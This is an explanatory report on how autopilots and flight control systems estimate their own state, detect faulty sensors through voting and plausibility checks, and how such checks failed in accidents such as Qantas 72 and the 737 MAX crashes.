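# Redundant and cross-checked state estimation in autonomous control systems

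## What is a state estimate, and how can it go wrong without warning?

Redundant and cross-checked state estimation is a branch of control engineering that addresses the danger of self-steering machines acting on wrong measurements. An airliner on autopilot, a spacecraft, a drone or a driverless car has to compute its own speed, position and attitude (the direction in which it points) from sensor readings. The result is the state estimate, the system's best guess of those quantities at a given moment. For drones, *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026), a collection of 1,396 real flight logs, defines the state as ten numbers: three for position, four for orientation and three for velocity. Other vehicles need other quantities; an airliner, for example, also needs its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air.

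A dead sensor is fairly easy to handle because the system can detect that data have stopped arriving. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* explains that the harder problem is a sensor that keeps sending legitimate-looking numbers about something that isn't happening. This report calls that problem silent degradation, meaning that an input has become wrong but still arrives on time, in the right format and with no fault flag.

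### One cycle of the control loop

ArduPilot's *Altitude Hold Mode*, a manual page for a widely used open-source autopilot, describes how a drone holds a set height, such as 30 m. A barometer measures air pressure, which falls with height, and the autopilot converts the pressure into an altitude. Software called the estimator combines this altitude with other readings into a height estimate. The controller subtracts the estimate from the desired 30 m and converts the difference into a desired climb rate, then an acceleration, and finally a motor output. The motors change their thrust, and the drone rises or sinks. This changes the pressure at the barometer, which takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats.

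The controller acts on the estimate and has no other access to the true height. According to a reply in *GPS and barometer altitudes very different*, a thread on the user forum of PX4, another open-source autopilot, the controller in altitude hold tries to maintain whatever height the estimator outputs, however the estimator arrived at it. A learned controller, usually a trained neural network, has the same limitation if it takes the estimate as its input.

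### The Kalman filter in one dimension

Most estimators of this kind are versions of the Kalman filter, a procedure from about 1960 that updates an estimate with every new measurement. In its simplest form, it tracks one number, here the height.

Let x be the latest height estimate, v the climb rate and Δt the time until the next reading. The filter first predicts the next height, p:

p = x + v·Δt

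The barometer then delivers a reading, z. Engineers call the difference z − p the innovation; the more general word, for any gap between a reading and its predicted value, is residual. The filter adds a fraction K of the innovation to the prediction, which gives the new estimate:

new x = p + K·(z − p)

K is the gain, and it lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the filter would ignore the barometer, and at 1 it would copy it. The filter sets K from two variances (a variance is an average squared error), P for the prediction and R for the barometer's noise:

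K = P / (P + R)

Lee (2026) derives the version for many quantities at once in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. In that version too, an uncertain prediction strengthens the correction and a noisy sensor weakens it. After each correction, the variance of the estimate falls to (1 − K)·P. Before the next reading, the filter adds Q to this variance to allow for gusts and other motion that the prediction leaves out.

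For example, if P = 0.25 m² and R = 1 m², then K = 0.2. Suppose the last estimate was 30.0 m, the drone is climbing at 1 m/s, and readings come every 0.1 s. The prediction is then 30.1 m. If the barometer reads 30.6 m, the innovation is 0.5 m and the new estimate is 30.2 m. The update reduces the variance to 0.20 m². If Q is 0.05 m², the variance returns to 0.25 m² before the next reading, so the gain stays at 0.2.

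All this assumes that the barometer's errors average out to zero, as random scatter does. A constant error passes into the estimate. Suppose the barometer suddenly starts to read 5 m high, while the climb rate comes from another source and is correct. Leaving noise aside, the first innovation is 5 m, which is easy to see. The filter then raises the estimate by 1 m, so the next innovation is 4 m, and the one after that is 3.2 m. After 20 readings, or two seconds, the innovation is below 6 cm and the estimate contains almost all of the error.

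A slow drift is worse than a sudden jump. If the barometer's error grows by 1 cm per second, the innovation settles at an average of 5 mm, while ordinary noise scatters it by more than a metre. After ten minutes of drift, the estimate is 6 m off. A test that rejects readings with large innovations would catch the jump if it acted at once, but it would miss the drift.

The estimator can also go wrong when the sensors are healthy. Kabaoglu and Sariel list causes including wrong models of the vehicle or its sensors, a poor initial estimate, and time steps that are too long. They add that the noise figures a filter needs can change over time, and that manufacturers often publish only averages or none at all.

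### The forms of sensor fault

Many sensor faults fit a simple model in which the reading equals a multiplier k times the true value, plus an offset d. *Research on Damage Analysis of Key Parts of UAV Flight Control System* (2023) models drone sensor faults this way. A healthy sensor has k = 1 and d = 0, apart from noise. Delay and dropout need a separate description because they affect when or whether a reading arrives.

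| Fault | What happens to the reading | Is there an immediate sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Readings stop, or fall to zero | Usually, unless zero is a believable value |
| Spike | A large error for a short time | Usually, if no real motion could produce it |
| Added noise | The scatter grows | Only if it grows a lot |
| Stuck value | The same number repeats | Only once the true value should have changed |
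| Constant bias | d is a fixed offset | A jump at the onset, then none |
| Drift | d changes slowly | None |
| Scale error | k differs from 1 | Little while the true value is near zero |
| Delay | Correct values arrive late | None if the time label is wrong too |

*Tureis* (2026), a paper on sensors in smart homes, mainly divides faults into fail-stop faults, which shut the sensor down, and non-fail-stop faults, which only generate incorrect data. Most entries in the table are non-fail-stop. PX4's *System Failure Injection*, which documents a tool for deliberately breaking sensors in tests, has a similar split. Its options include "off" (no data), "garbage" (random noise), "stuck", "delayed" and "wrong" (invalid values that still look reasonable).

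Sensor faults often have mundane physical causes. Balaban, Saxena and colleagues review the common sensor types in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*. When a temperature probe's bond to a surface degrades, the probe sits cooler than the surface and its readings become biased. A resistance thermometer can drift by several degrees a year after long exposure to heat. When the crystal in a vibration sensor starts to come loose, it receives less of the stress, and the readings shrink by a scale factor. The errors they collected from the literature are large, with a median of 20% of the nominal value for bias and 29% for drift by the end of the record. These figures come from a small number of published cases across several kinds of sensor, so they illustrate what can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

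The same team added simulated sensor faults to real data from an electromechanical actuator and trained a neural network to tell the faults apart. When they varied the speed of a temperature drift, the share of cases in which the network detected a fault but misidentified it was generally under 8%, but reached up to 16% when the drift was slow. The network was also more likely to miss slow drifts entirely, because they were hard to tell from healthy data.

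Delay is easy to overlook because every individual value is correct. NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity had this fault on its sixth flight, in May 2021. It estimated its motion from a downward-facing camera that took 30 images a second, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Mars helicopter lands safely after serious inflight anomaly*. NASA reported that about 54 seconds into the flight a single image went missing, and all later images arrived with inaccurate timestamps. The navigation software compared where ground features should appear with where they did appear and corrected its estimate by the difference, so each correction was now based on a wrong time, even though the images themselves were fine. The helicopter flew erratically for the rest of the flight but landed within five metres of its target.

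### How feedback hides a fault

If the hovering drone's barometer begins to read 5 m high and the filter absorbs the error into its estimate, the control loop turns the wrong reading into a wrong height and removes the visible symptom.

| Moment | True height | Estimate on the display | Error that the controller corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 30 m | 30 m | none |
| Just after it | 30 m | 35 m | 5 m too high |
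| During the descent | 27 m | 32 m | 2 m too high |
| Settled | 25 m | 30 m | none |

The drone now hovers 5 m too low, but its display shows perfect tracking. If h is the true height and b is the bias, the controller drives h + b to the target, so h ends up at the target minus b. Once the loop has settled, the displayed error is zero whatever the value of b, so an operator cannot learn anything about b from it.

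Autopilot manuals describe this behaviour. PX4's *Static Pressure Buildup* explains that air flowing over a drone can change the pressure inside its hull. When the drone stops moving, the pressure drops, the barometer gives a higher altitude, and the drone descends to compensate. ArduPilot documents a momentary altitude loss of 1 to 2 m when a drone levels out after fast forward flight, because a pocket of low pressure forms above the autopilot. PX4 advises users to check that the estimated altitude follows the target before attempting a repair. That check can help rule out a faulty controller, but a drone with a biased barometer passes it.

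Errors of 5 m are realistic, though the two examples here are each a single user's report. Steinhaus (2015), in *Baro vs. GPS altitude in longer auto missions*, a post to a developers' mailing list, reported a barometric altitude error of more than 8 m on a 20-minute flight. He noted that the autopilot's landing routine ended its fast descent at an indicated 10 m, which on that flight left only 2 m to stop. Another user, in *Copter is Flying ~3m below the height set in Mission Planner*, described a drone that flew at about 3 m when commanded to 6 m, though its indicated altitude was zero on both arming and landing. Someone replied with a guess that air from the propellers was disturbing the barometer. Nobody in the exchange had confirmed this, but if it is right, a check on the ground would find nothing, because the fault exists only while the motors run.

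### Finding a fault, locating it and responding

Detection means finding that something is wrong, and isolation means finding which input is wrong. Recovery is what the system does next, for example switching to another sensor, landing, or handing over to a simpler fallback controller. If two barometers differ by 5 m, the system can detect a fault but can't isolate it, since either barometer could be faulty.

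Detectors make two kinds of error. A false alarm rejects a good input, and a missed detection accepts a bad one. Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but missed detections more common. Suppose a system compares two barometers ten times a second, and each has random noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m. If the alarm is set to a difference of 2.8 m, healthy barometers trigger it about once every two seconds. Raising the threshold to 5.7 m reduces this to about once every 30 minutes, but each comparison then misses a 5 m bias about two times in three.

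Evidence that a reading is wrong can come from another sensor of the same kind, a check of whether the reading is physically plausible, or a model that links different quantities. Each check would affect the drone hovering at 25 m differently.

A second barometer would reveal a defect in the first, and a third would let the system outvote the faulty one. A channel is the complete path from a sensor through its electronics to the point of comparison, and duplicate channels help only if they do not share the cause of the error. If the weather has changed the air pressure, all three barometers read 5 m high, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

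The sudden jump at the onset is a clue, because no drone rises 5 m in a tenth of a second. Once the drone has settled, an indicated height of 30 m is believable. Kabaoglu and Sariel warn that faulty inputs "can still appear nominal" when a monitor checks each stream in isolation, and they recommend examining the streams together. In one of their examples, a drone's altitude increases notably while its thrust decreases. Either change is normal alone, but the two contradict each other in ordinary flight.

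A model can quantify such comparisons. The accelerometers registered no upward push when the barometer jumped, so a height predicted from them would differ from the new reading by 5 m. The comparison is much less effective at detecting a slow drift, because accelerometer errors also accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, grows to a height error of 1,800 m in ten minutes. To detect a slow drift, the drone needs a height measured by a different physical principle, such as a downward rangefinder or satellite navigation. PX4 cautions against relying on GPS alone for altitude, since reflections from buildings make it inaccurate in cities.

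## How do duplicate sensors outvote a faulty one?

Airliners carry duplicate sensors and computers, and software compares their outputs many times a second to find any that are faulty. The protection this gives depends on the number of duplicates and the rules for rejecting a unit.

### Two, three and four channels

Suppose an aircraft has two airspeed channels, and they read 250 and 290 knots. Comparing the readings can't show which channel is wrong, so the system has to find other evidence, leave the decision to the pilots or stop using airspeed.

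Healthy sensors should roughly agree, so if one of three airspeed sensors reads 290 knots and the other two read about 251, the 290 is wrong, provided that only one sensor is faulty. The system can drop that sensor and continue with the other two. If one of those fails later, the system can detect a fault but can't tell which sensor is wrong.

A fourth channel lets the system isolate a second fault, as long as it has already rejected the first. If two of the four fail at once and in the same way, the readings might be 250, 251, 290 and 291, which leaves no majority.

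*Airborne Advanced Reconfigurable Computer System (ARCS)*, a design study for a new airliner, proposed a triple computer that drops from three channels to two and then to one as faults accumulate. It also readmits a channel whose fault proves temporary. Dropping from two channels to one requires evidence beyond the comparison between them, such as a self-test that only one computer passes.

The Space Shuttle shared sensor data among four computers. *Data Processing*, a description of the Shuttle's avionics, explains that each computer requested data from its own rate gyro, a sensor that measures how fast the vehicle is turning. The other three received the transmission at the same time. Every computer therefore had all the redundant readings, but none could interfere with another's sensors.

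### Inside a three-channel voter

A typical voter for three channels repeats these steps with every new set of readings:

1. Ignore any reading that arrives with an invalid flag.
2. Select the middle value of the three as the output. This is mid-value selection.
3. Calculate the gap between each reading and the selected value, and compare it with a threshold.
4. If a channel's gap stays above the threshold for a set period, the persistence time, reject that channel.
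5. Leave the rejected channel out for the rest of the flight and use the other two, for example by averaging them.

The flight control computers on an Airbus A330 used the middle value from three sensor units for most quantities, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011). If one unit's value stayed too far from the middle for too long, the computers rejected the relevant part of that unit for the rest of the flight. The crew received no warning or caution message about the rejection.

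For example, three airspeed channels might read 249, 250 and 252 knots, with a threshold of 10 knots and a persistence time of one second. The aircraft's speed is constant, but channel A develops a fault and its reading starts to climb by 2 knots per second.

| Time | A | B | C | Selected value | Gap between A and selected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 249 | 250 | 252 | 250 | 1 |
| 1 s | 251 | 250 | 252 | 251 | 0 |
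| 2 s | 253 | 250 | 252 | 252 | 1 |
| 6.5 s | 262 | 250 | 252 | 252 | 10 |
| 7.5 s | 264 | 250 | 252 | 252 | 12 |

Channel A reaches the threshold at 6.5 seconds, and the voter rejects it a second later. The output then becomes the average of B and C, 251 knots. Throughout the fault, the output moves by no more than 2 knots, because the middle of three readings can't lie outside the range of the two healthy ones. Averaging all three channels would have raised the output to 255 knots by the time of the rejection, and it would have kept rising if the voter hadn't rejected A.

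The voter also catches slow drifts, which the innovation test missed in the hovering drone. B and C do not follow A, so the gap between A and the other two keeps growing. If A drifted upwards by only 1 knot per minute, the gap would cross the threshold after 13 minutes.

### What the threshold and the persistence time cost

With a threshold of 3 knots, the voter in the example would reject A after four seconds instead of seven and a half. But B and C differ by 2 knots even when they are healthy. If a few seconds of sideslip made one healthy probe read 5 knots low, the voter would reject that channel for the rest of the flight. The airspeed would still be correct, but only two channels would remain, and if one of them then failed, the voter could not identify which one was faulty.

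A threshold of 30 knots would avoid that false alarm but delay the rejection of A until 17.5 seconds, when A reads 284 knots. The delay is dangerous only if a second sensor fails, because until then the output stays at 252 knots. Suppose A instead has a constant bias and reads 277 knots, 25 above C and within the threshold. Later, B also fails and starts to climb. Once B passes 252 knots, it is the middle value, and the output follows it up to 277, where A becomes the middle value. C is now the only healthy channel, and the system uses an airspeed 25 knots too high without raising an alarm, because no gap exceeds 30 knots. A 10-knot threshold would have removed A long before B failed.

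The persistence time prevents brief disturbances from causing a permanent rejection. For angle of attack, the A330's computers compared the three values 25 times a second and rejected a channel only if it deviated for more than one second, or about 25 comparisons in a row. If noise pushed a healthy channel over the threshold in one comparison out of ten, and each comparison were independent, a run of 25 would practically never occur. A sideslip that lasts for several seconds would still cause a false alarm. The persistence time also lets a channel send any number of wrong values without being rejected, if each burst is short enough, so the output needs separate protection from those bursts. Mid-value selection provides this automatically, but the A330 did not use it for angle of attack.

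### The arithmetic of independent faults

Let p be the probability that a channel fails during a flight, and suppose that failures are independent, so that one channel's failure makes another's no more likely. There are three ways to pick the two channels that fail, and one way for all three to fail. The probability that at least two of three fail is therefore:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 0.001, this comes to 0.000002998, or about 3 in a million. The same reasoning applies to other numbers of channels.

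| Channels | Event that leaves no way to pick a good reading by comparison | Probability per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The channel fails | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | Either channel fails | 2 in 1,000 |
| 3 | At least two fail | 3 in a million |
| 4 | At least three fail, one after another | 4 in a billion |

A system with two channels loses a usable airspeed twice as often as a system with one, but it can detect the loss. The table also shows the effect of a false alarm. If a voter with three channels rejects a healthy one at the start of a flight, the chance that the next fault will defeat it rises from 3 in a million to 2 in 1,000, a factor of nearly 700.

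At these rates, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would have about three single failures a day and one double failure a year. Duplicate channels don't make failures rarer, and they give maintenance crews more equipment to repair.

The risk of losing two channels is only 3 in a million if the channels fail independently. If a shared cause, such as ice on the probes, also disabled two channels once in every 100,000 flights, it would add 10 in a million and account for most of the risk.

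### How Boeing and Airbus arrange their computers

Computers fail too, so aircraft with electronic flight controls duplicate them as well as the sensors. The Boeing 777 has three digital primary flight computers and four mainly analogue units called actuator control electronics. According to FlightGlobal, the actuator units read the sensors on the pilots' controls and on the actuators that move the control surfaces, convert the positions to digital values and send them over three data buses. Each primary flight computer contains three computing lanes with different processors, so engineers call the design triple-triple redundant.

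The four actuator units divide the work to match the aircraft's hydraulic systems rather than providing a four-way vote. According to FlightGlobal, a total failure of one unit has the same effect as the failure of a hydraulic system.

The patent application *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems* (Yeh, 2005) describes the same combination of at least three computing channels and four actuator channels, with asynchronous communication between them. In an asynchronous design, the channels sample at slightly different moments. If an aircraft is pitching at 3 degrees per second and two healthy channels sample its attitude 20 milliseconds apart, their readings differ by 0.06 degrees. Requiring identical values would lead to healthy channels being rejected all the time, so the comparison threshold has to allow for the timing difference.

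The Airbus A330 has three primary and two secondary flight control computers, and the ATSB describes each as a self-checking pair. In each pair, a command lane calculates the orders for the control surfaces, and a monitor lane repeats the calculation and compares the results. The lanes have separate processors, memories, power supplies and input circuits. Different teams wrote their software, but from the same specification.

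When the two results differ by more than a threshold for longer than a set time, there is no third lane to show which is right. If the disagreement concerns the overall orders, the whole computer stops working and the next one takes over. If it concerns the position of one control surface, the computer stops controlling that surface but keeps its other functions. Four of the five computers can drive the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down.

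When pairs and voters check computers, they can detect when a computer processes its inputs differently from its neighbours. But if all the computers receive the same wrong reading and apply the same rules to it, they will agree on a wrong command, so a separate comparison of the sensors has to stop the bad reading first.

### Units that send different values to different receivers

The voters described so far rely on a faulty sensor sending the same wrong number to every computer, which electronics do not guarantee. If a worn transmitter produces a voltage midway between the levels for 0 and 1, one receiver may read a 0 where another reads a 1. Engineers call a fault that looks different to different receivers a Byzantine fault.

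Byzantine faults are named after a puzzle about generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that with oral messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. Tolerating m faulty units therefore requires at least 3m + 1 units in total, which is four units for one fault and seven for two.

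A small case shows why three units are too few. Unit A has to pass an airspeed to units B and C, which then relay to each other what they received. The healthy units must all adopt the same number, and if A is healthy, that number must be the one it sent. Suppose B receives 250 knots from A, while C reports that A sent 290. There are two possible explanations:

- C is faulty and altered the message. B must then use 250.
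- A is faulty and sent 250 to B but 290 to C. B and C must then agree on a number.

B receives identical messages in both cases, so it has to use the number that came directly from A in both. C must also use the number it got directly from A, for the same reason. When A is faulty, B therefore uses 250 and C uses 290, so two healthy units hold different airspeeds.

With a fourth unit, D, each receiver gets one number from A and two relayed numbers, and uses the middle one. If D is faulty, B and C each hold two copies of A's true value, so D can't change the result. If A is faulty and sends 250, 290 and 330, B, C and D relay those numbers correctly, so all three get the same set and select 290. That number may be wrong, but the healthy units agree on it.

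"Oral" here means that a receiver has no proof of what the original sender sent. If every message carried a signature that a faulty unit could not forge, C could not pass off an altered number as A's, and the limit of 3m + 1 would no longer apply.

Mid-value selection gives partial protection even without the fourth unit. If three computers each take the middle reading from the same three sensors, and one sensor sends a different number to each computer, every computer still selects a value between the two healthy readings. In the airspeed example, their outputs could differ by at most 2 knots. Yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to reject a sensor, are more vulnerable. One computer might measure a gap of 12 knots and reject the sensor, while another measures 8 knots and keeps it. They then use different sets of sensors for the rest of the flight, so a later fault can affect them differently.

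Driscoll and colleagues wrote *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (2003) for practitioners because they thought the people who build highly dependable systems did not yet understand Byzantine faults well enough. They reported that, about 20 years after the original proof, many misconceptions remained about how these faults arise and what makes a system vulnerable to them.

### Qantas flight 72

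An accident in 2008 showed that one faulty unit could defeat a voter even when the other two units were working normally. On 7 October, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 ft when one of its three air data inertial reference units began to send intermittent wrong values. These units supply the flight control computers with airspeed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack. About two minutes later, the computers pitched the nose down hard enough to throw most of the unbelted people against the ceiling. The ATSB counted at least 119 injured among the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

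The wrong angle-of-attack values were marked as valid. According to the ATSB, the faulty unit probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another. Its built-in tests did not check for that kind of error.

Airbus did not use mid-value selection for angle of attack because one of the three sensors was on the left side of the fuselage and the other two were close together on the right. In a sideslip, the two on the right could both be wrong by a similar amount, and the voter would then reject the left one even if it was the most accurate. The computers therefore averaged sensor 1, on the left, with sensor 2, on the right, and limited how fast the result could change. To handle sudden deviations, they held the last good result for 1.2 seconds if sensor 1 or sensor 2 moved too far from the middle of the three values. Separately, they rejected any unit whose value deviated for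 more than one second.

This method handled a single spike, a permanent jump and a gradual runaway. In a runaway, the bad value had only a small effect before it crossed the threshold. The computers then held the old result while the one-second check rejected the faulty unit, and afterwards they averaged the two healthy sensors.

Two short spikes 1.2 seconds apart got through. Airbus reconstructed the first pitch-down in a simulation:

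| Time after the start of the first spike | Sensor 1 | Value that the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | Spike begins | 2.3°, held |
| Less than 1 s | Spike ends, so there is no rejection | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | Second spike, 50.6° | 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| About 1.6 s | Second spike ends | Falls gradually from 26° |

At the end of the 1.2 seconds, while the second spike was present, the computers accepted one new average without comparing it with the middle value or limiting its rate of change. When the spike ended, the rate limit, which was meant to guard against false readings, applied again and slowed the return to the correct value.

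An angle of 26 degrees would mean the wing had lost lift or was about to. Two protective functions responded, one moving the elevators by 4 degrees and the other by 6. For about 1.8 seconds the pilot's attempts to raise the nose had no effect, and the aircraft lost 690 ft before returning to its previous altitude.

Simple mid-value selection would have ignored both spikes because the other two sensors were reading correctly. Airbus had replaced it to avoid being misled by two sensors that were wrong at the same time, but the new method accepted bad data from a single faulty unit.

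The command and monitor lanes did not prevent the accident. They detected a disagreement only because they sampled the spikes at slightly different times, and by then the elevators had moved. Control passed to other computers, which used the same algorithm on data from the same faulty unit. The aircraft pitched down again, less severely, 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the first pitch-down.

The flaw needed a very rare trigger, and peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations had all failed to reveal it during development. ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, and only three occurrences of the sensor unit's fault in over 128 million hours of operation. According to ATSB's record of the safety issue, *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that incorrect data from any one unit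 cannot affect it.

### The A320 grounding of 2025

In a more recent case, investigators suspect that data was corrupted inside a flight control computer. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down at 35,000 ft in smooth air. It lost about 100 ft, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's text on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of the board's records. Airbus's initial assessment identified a concern with the software design of the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which help control the aircraft's pitch and roll, as a possible contributing factor.

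Airbus (2025) said its analysis showed that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, which engineers call a single-event upset. This changes the stored value without permanently damaging the memory. Airbus requested immediate changes to about 6,000 aircraft (the count is from ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight.

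Engineers expect redundancy to contain a flipped bit. An article published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club makes the standard argument that the flip affects only one of three channels and the other two outvote it. Software can add a similar vote inside a single computer. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, a safety engineers' mailing-list discussion, Daniels (2025) recalled that his team on the Airbus A380's landing gear system had to store three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. If a particle altered one copy, the software could detect the mismatch and restore the value from another.

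The A320's computers also pair a command lane with a monitor lane, so comparing the two lanes should have caught a wrong calculation in one of them. It is not publicly known why this check did not prevent the pitch-down. The official statements do not identify the corrupted data or explain how the error reached the elevators.

Some check seems to have detected a fault. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* quotes the airline's report to the US regulator, which lists a pitch fault in ELAC 2 and says that the airline replaced the unit. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice from France's accident investigators, says that the nose-down movement lasted four to five seconds and "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover". The comparison may have worked, but its persistence time may have let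 a wrong order reach the elevators first. The handover to another computer could also have caused or prolonged the movement, or the corrupted value could have affected both lanes in the same way, leaving no difference to detect. There is not enough public evidence to choose between these explanations.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, bars the L104 version of the computer from the affected aircraft but accepts the L103+ version. Radiation reaches both versions, so barring only L104 suggests that something specific to it made it more vulnerable, which fits the concern about software design. EASA has not said what that was, and its directive still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

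## How can a reading be checked for plausibility?

The Boeing 737 has only two angle-of-attack vanes, small metal fins on either side of the nose that turn with the airflow. If their readings disagree, voting can't determine which is right. A reasonableness check tests whether each reading, taken separately, is physically possible and fits what the aircraft is doing.

### Five tests of one vane

Suppose an airliner's angle-of-attack vane sends 20 readings a second and the true angle is 3°. The limits below are illustrative, and a manufacturer would derive its own from flight data.

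A range check rejects any reading outside fixed limits, here −15° to 40°. It catches a large spike but accepts any reading less than 37° too high.

A rate-of-change check limits how fast the reading may change, here 40° per second, or 2° from one reading to the next. Suppose the vane jumps to 24° and stays there. If the software compares each reading with the one before, it rejects the first bad reading but accepts the next, because the reading has stopped changing. If it instead compares each reading with the last accepted one, and allows another 2° for each interval that passes, it accepts the 24° after about half a second. To reject the faulty readings for longer, the software has to record the jump and require other evidence before using the vane again.

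A stuck-value check raises an alarm if the reading moves by less than 0.1° in ten seconds while the airspeed is above 100 knots. Air is rarely smooth enough to keep a working vane that still. The airspeed condition prevents false alarms on parked aircraft, whose vanes may not move at all.

The range can also depend on the phase of flight. With the flaps up and the airspeed above 200 knots, limits of −3° to 10° would suit normal flight, and a vane reading of 24° would fail the check.

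The last test uses a related quantity. With the wings level and the air still,

angle of attack = pitch angle − climb angle

An aircraft that flies at 250 knots (129 m/s) and climbs at 9 m/s has a climb angle of 4°. If its nose points 7° above the horizon, the angle-of-attack vane should read 3°. In this example, the reading fails the check if it differs from the calculated angle by more than 5° for longer than two seconds. A much tighter limit would cause false alarms in gusts, since an updraft of 10 m/s raises the true angle of attack by 4.4° before the aircraft's path changes.

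| Fault | Range | Rate of change | Stuck value | Phase of flight | Related quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout to 0° | Misses | Catches the fall | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Brief spike to 50° | Catches | Catches | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| Added noise | Misses unless extreme | Catches if large | Misses | Catches if large | Misses |
| Stuck at 3° | Misses | Misses | Catches | Misses | Catches once the true angle has moved by 5° |
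| Bias of 21° | Misses | Catches only the onset | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Drift of 1° per minute | Catches after 37 minutes | Misses | Misses | Catches after 7 minutes | Catches after 5 minutes |
| Scale error, k = 2 | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches once the true angle exceeds 5° | Catches once the true angle exceeds 5° |
| Delay of 1 second | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses in ordinary flight |

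A 3° bias present from the start passes all five tests. The last two tests also use other measurements, which may themselves depend on the vane. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), a faulty vane on a 737 can lead to wrong airspeed and altitude data. A climb angle calculated from those data would contain part of the vane's error, which would weaken the check.

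### When a true reading looks impossible

The 10° limit works because airliners don't normally fly fast at a high angle of attack with the flaps up. But if a pilot pulls up sharply to avoid a collision, the true angle might reach 15°, and the phase check would then reject both healthy vanes when the stall warning depends on them.

Something similar happened on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that stalled over the Atlantic in 2009. The French investigation found that the aircraft's systems treated angle-of-attack values as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. An airliner in normal flight is never that slow, so the rule ordinarily matters only on the ground. In the stall, the angle of attack exceeded 40° and the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. It could sound again when the pilot lowered the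 nose and the measured speed rose.

A designer can make such false alarms less common by requiring a second sign of failure, such as disagreement between the vanes. Two healthy vanes that both read 15° would then pass, but so would two vanes frozen at the same wrong angle.

### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

The engines of the 737 MAX differ in size and position from those of earlier 737s. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent, according to the *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration. MCAS lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a large adjustable surface on the tail. Boeing designed it to act in manual flight, with the flaps up and at an elevated angle of attack.

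The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but MCAS used readings from only one at a time. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) concluded that weaknesses in Boeing's safety assessment had left the company unaware of the risk of relying on a single source.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Mechanics had replaced the left vane's sensor the day before. The replacement was off by 21°, and the test after installation did not reveal the error, according to an Indonesian investigator quoted by the news agency Antara. On the aircraft's previous flight, the same error had triggered MCAS and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Fortune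 (2018) reported that on the accident flight, the captain's sensor read more than 20° higher than the other, and the stick shaker operated only on his side.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. As the aircraft lifted off, the left angle-of-attack reading rose from 11.1° to 35.7° and then to 74.5°, while the right one stayed at about 15°, according to FlightGlobal. Investigators agree that the left reading was wrong but disagree about why. The Ethiopian inquiry pointed to electrical glitches since the aircraft's delivery, while the US National Transportation Safety Board considers a bird strike more plausible. The Ethiopian report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, lists a probable cause of the crash as repeated nose-down commands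 from MCAS due to erroneous angle-of-attack input. BEA (2023) agreed with the Ethiopian analysis of MCAS but wanted a fuller examination of the crew's performance.

The illustrative rules above, together with a comparison of the two vanes, would have given these results:

| Test | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 5.5° limit | Fails by a wide margin (21°) | Passes at 11.1°, then fails (21° and later 59°) |
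| Range | Passes | Passes at 35.7°, fails at 74.5° |
| Rate of change | Passes, since the error was there before take-off | Fails if the last rise, of 39°, took less than a second |
| Stuck value | Passes, since a biased vane still moves | Fails if the reading then stays at 74.5° |
| Phase of flight | Fails once the aircraft is fast and the flaps are up | Fails once the aircraft is fast and the flaps are up |
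| Related quantity | Fails | Fails |

The simplest test, subtracting one sensor's reading from the other's, would have exposed both faults. The Lion Air error was harder to catch with the other tests because it was constant and produced a plausible reading, so a range check would not have detected it.

Feedback hid the error in the hovering drone but exposed it on the MAX. Lowering the MAX's nose reduced the true angle of attack but not the vane's error, so the reason for the nose-down command remained. With a bias of 21°, the vane would still have read 11° at a true angle of −10°.

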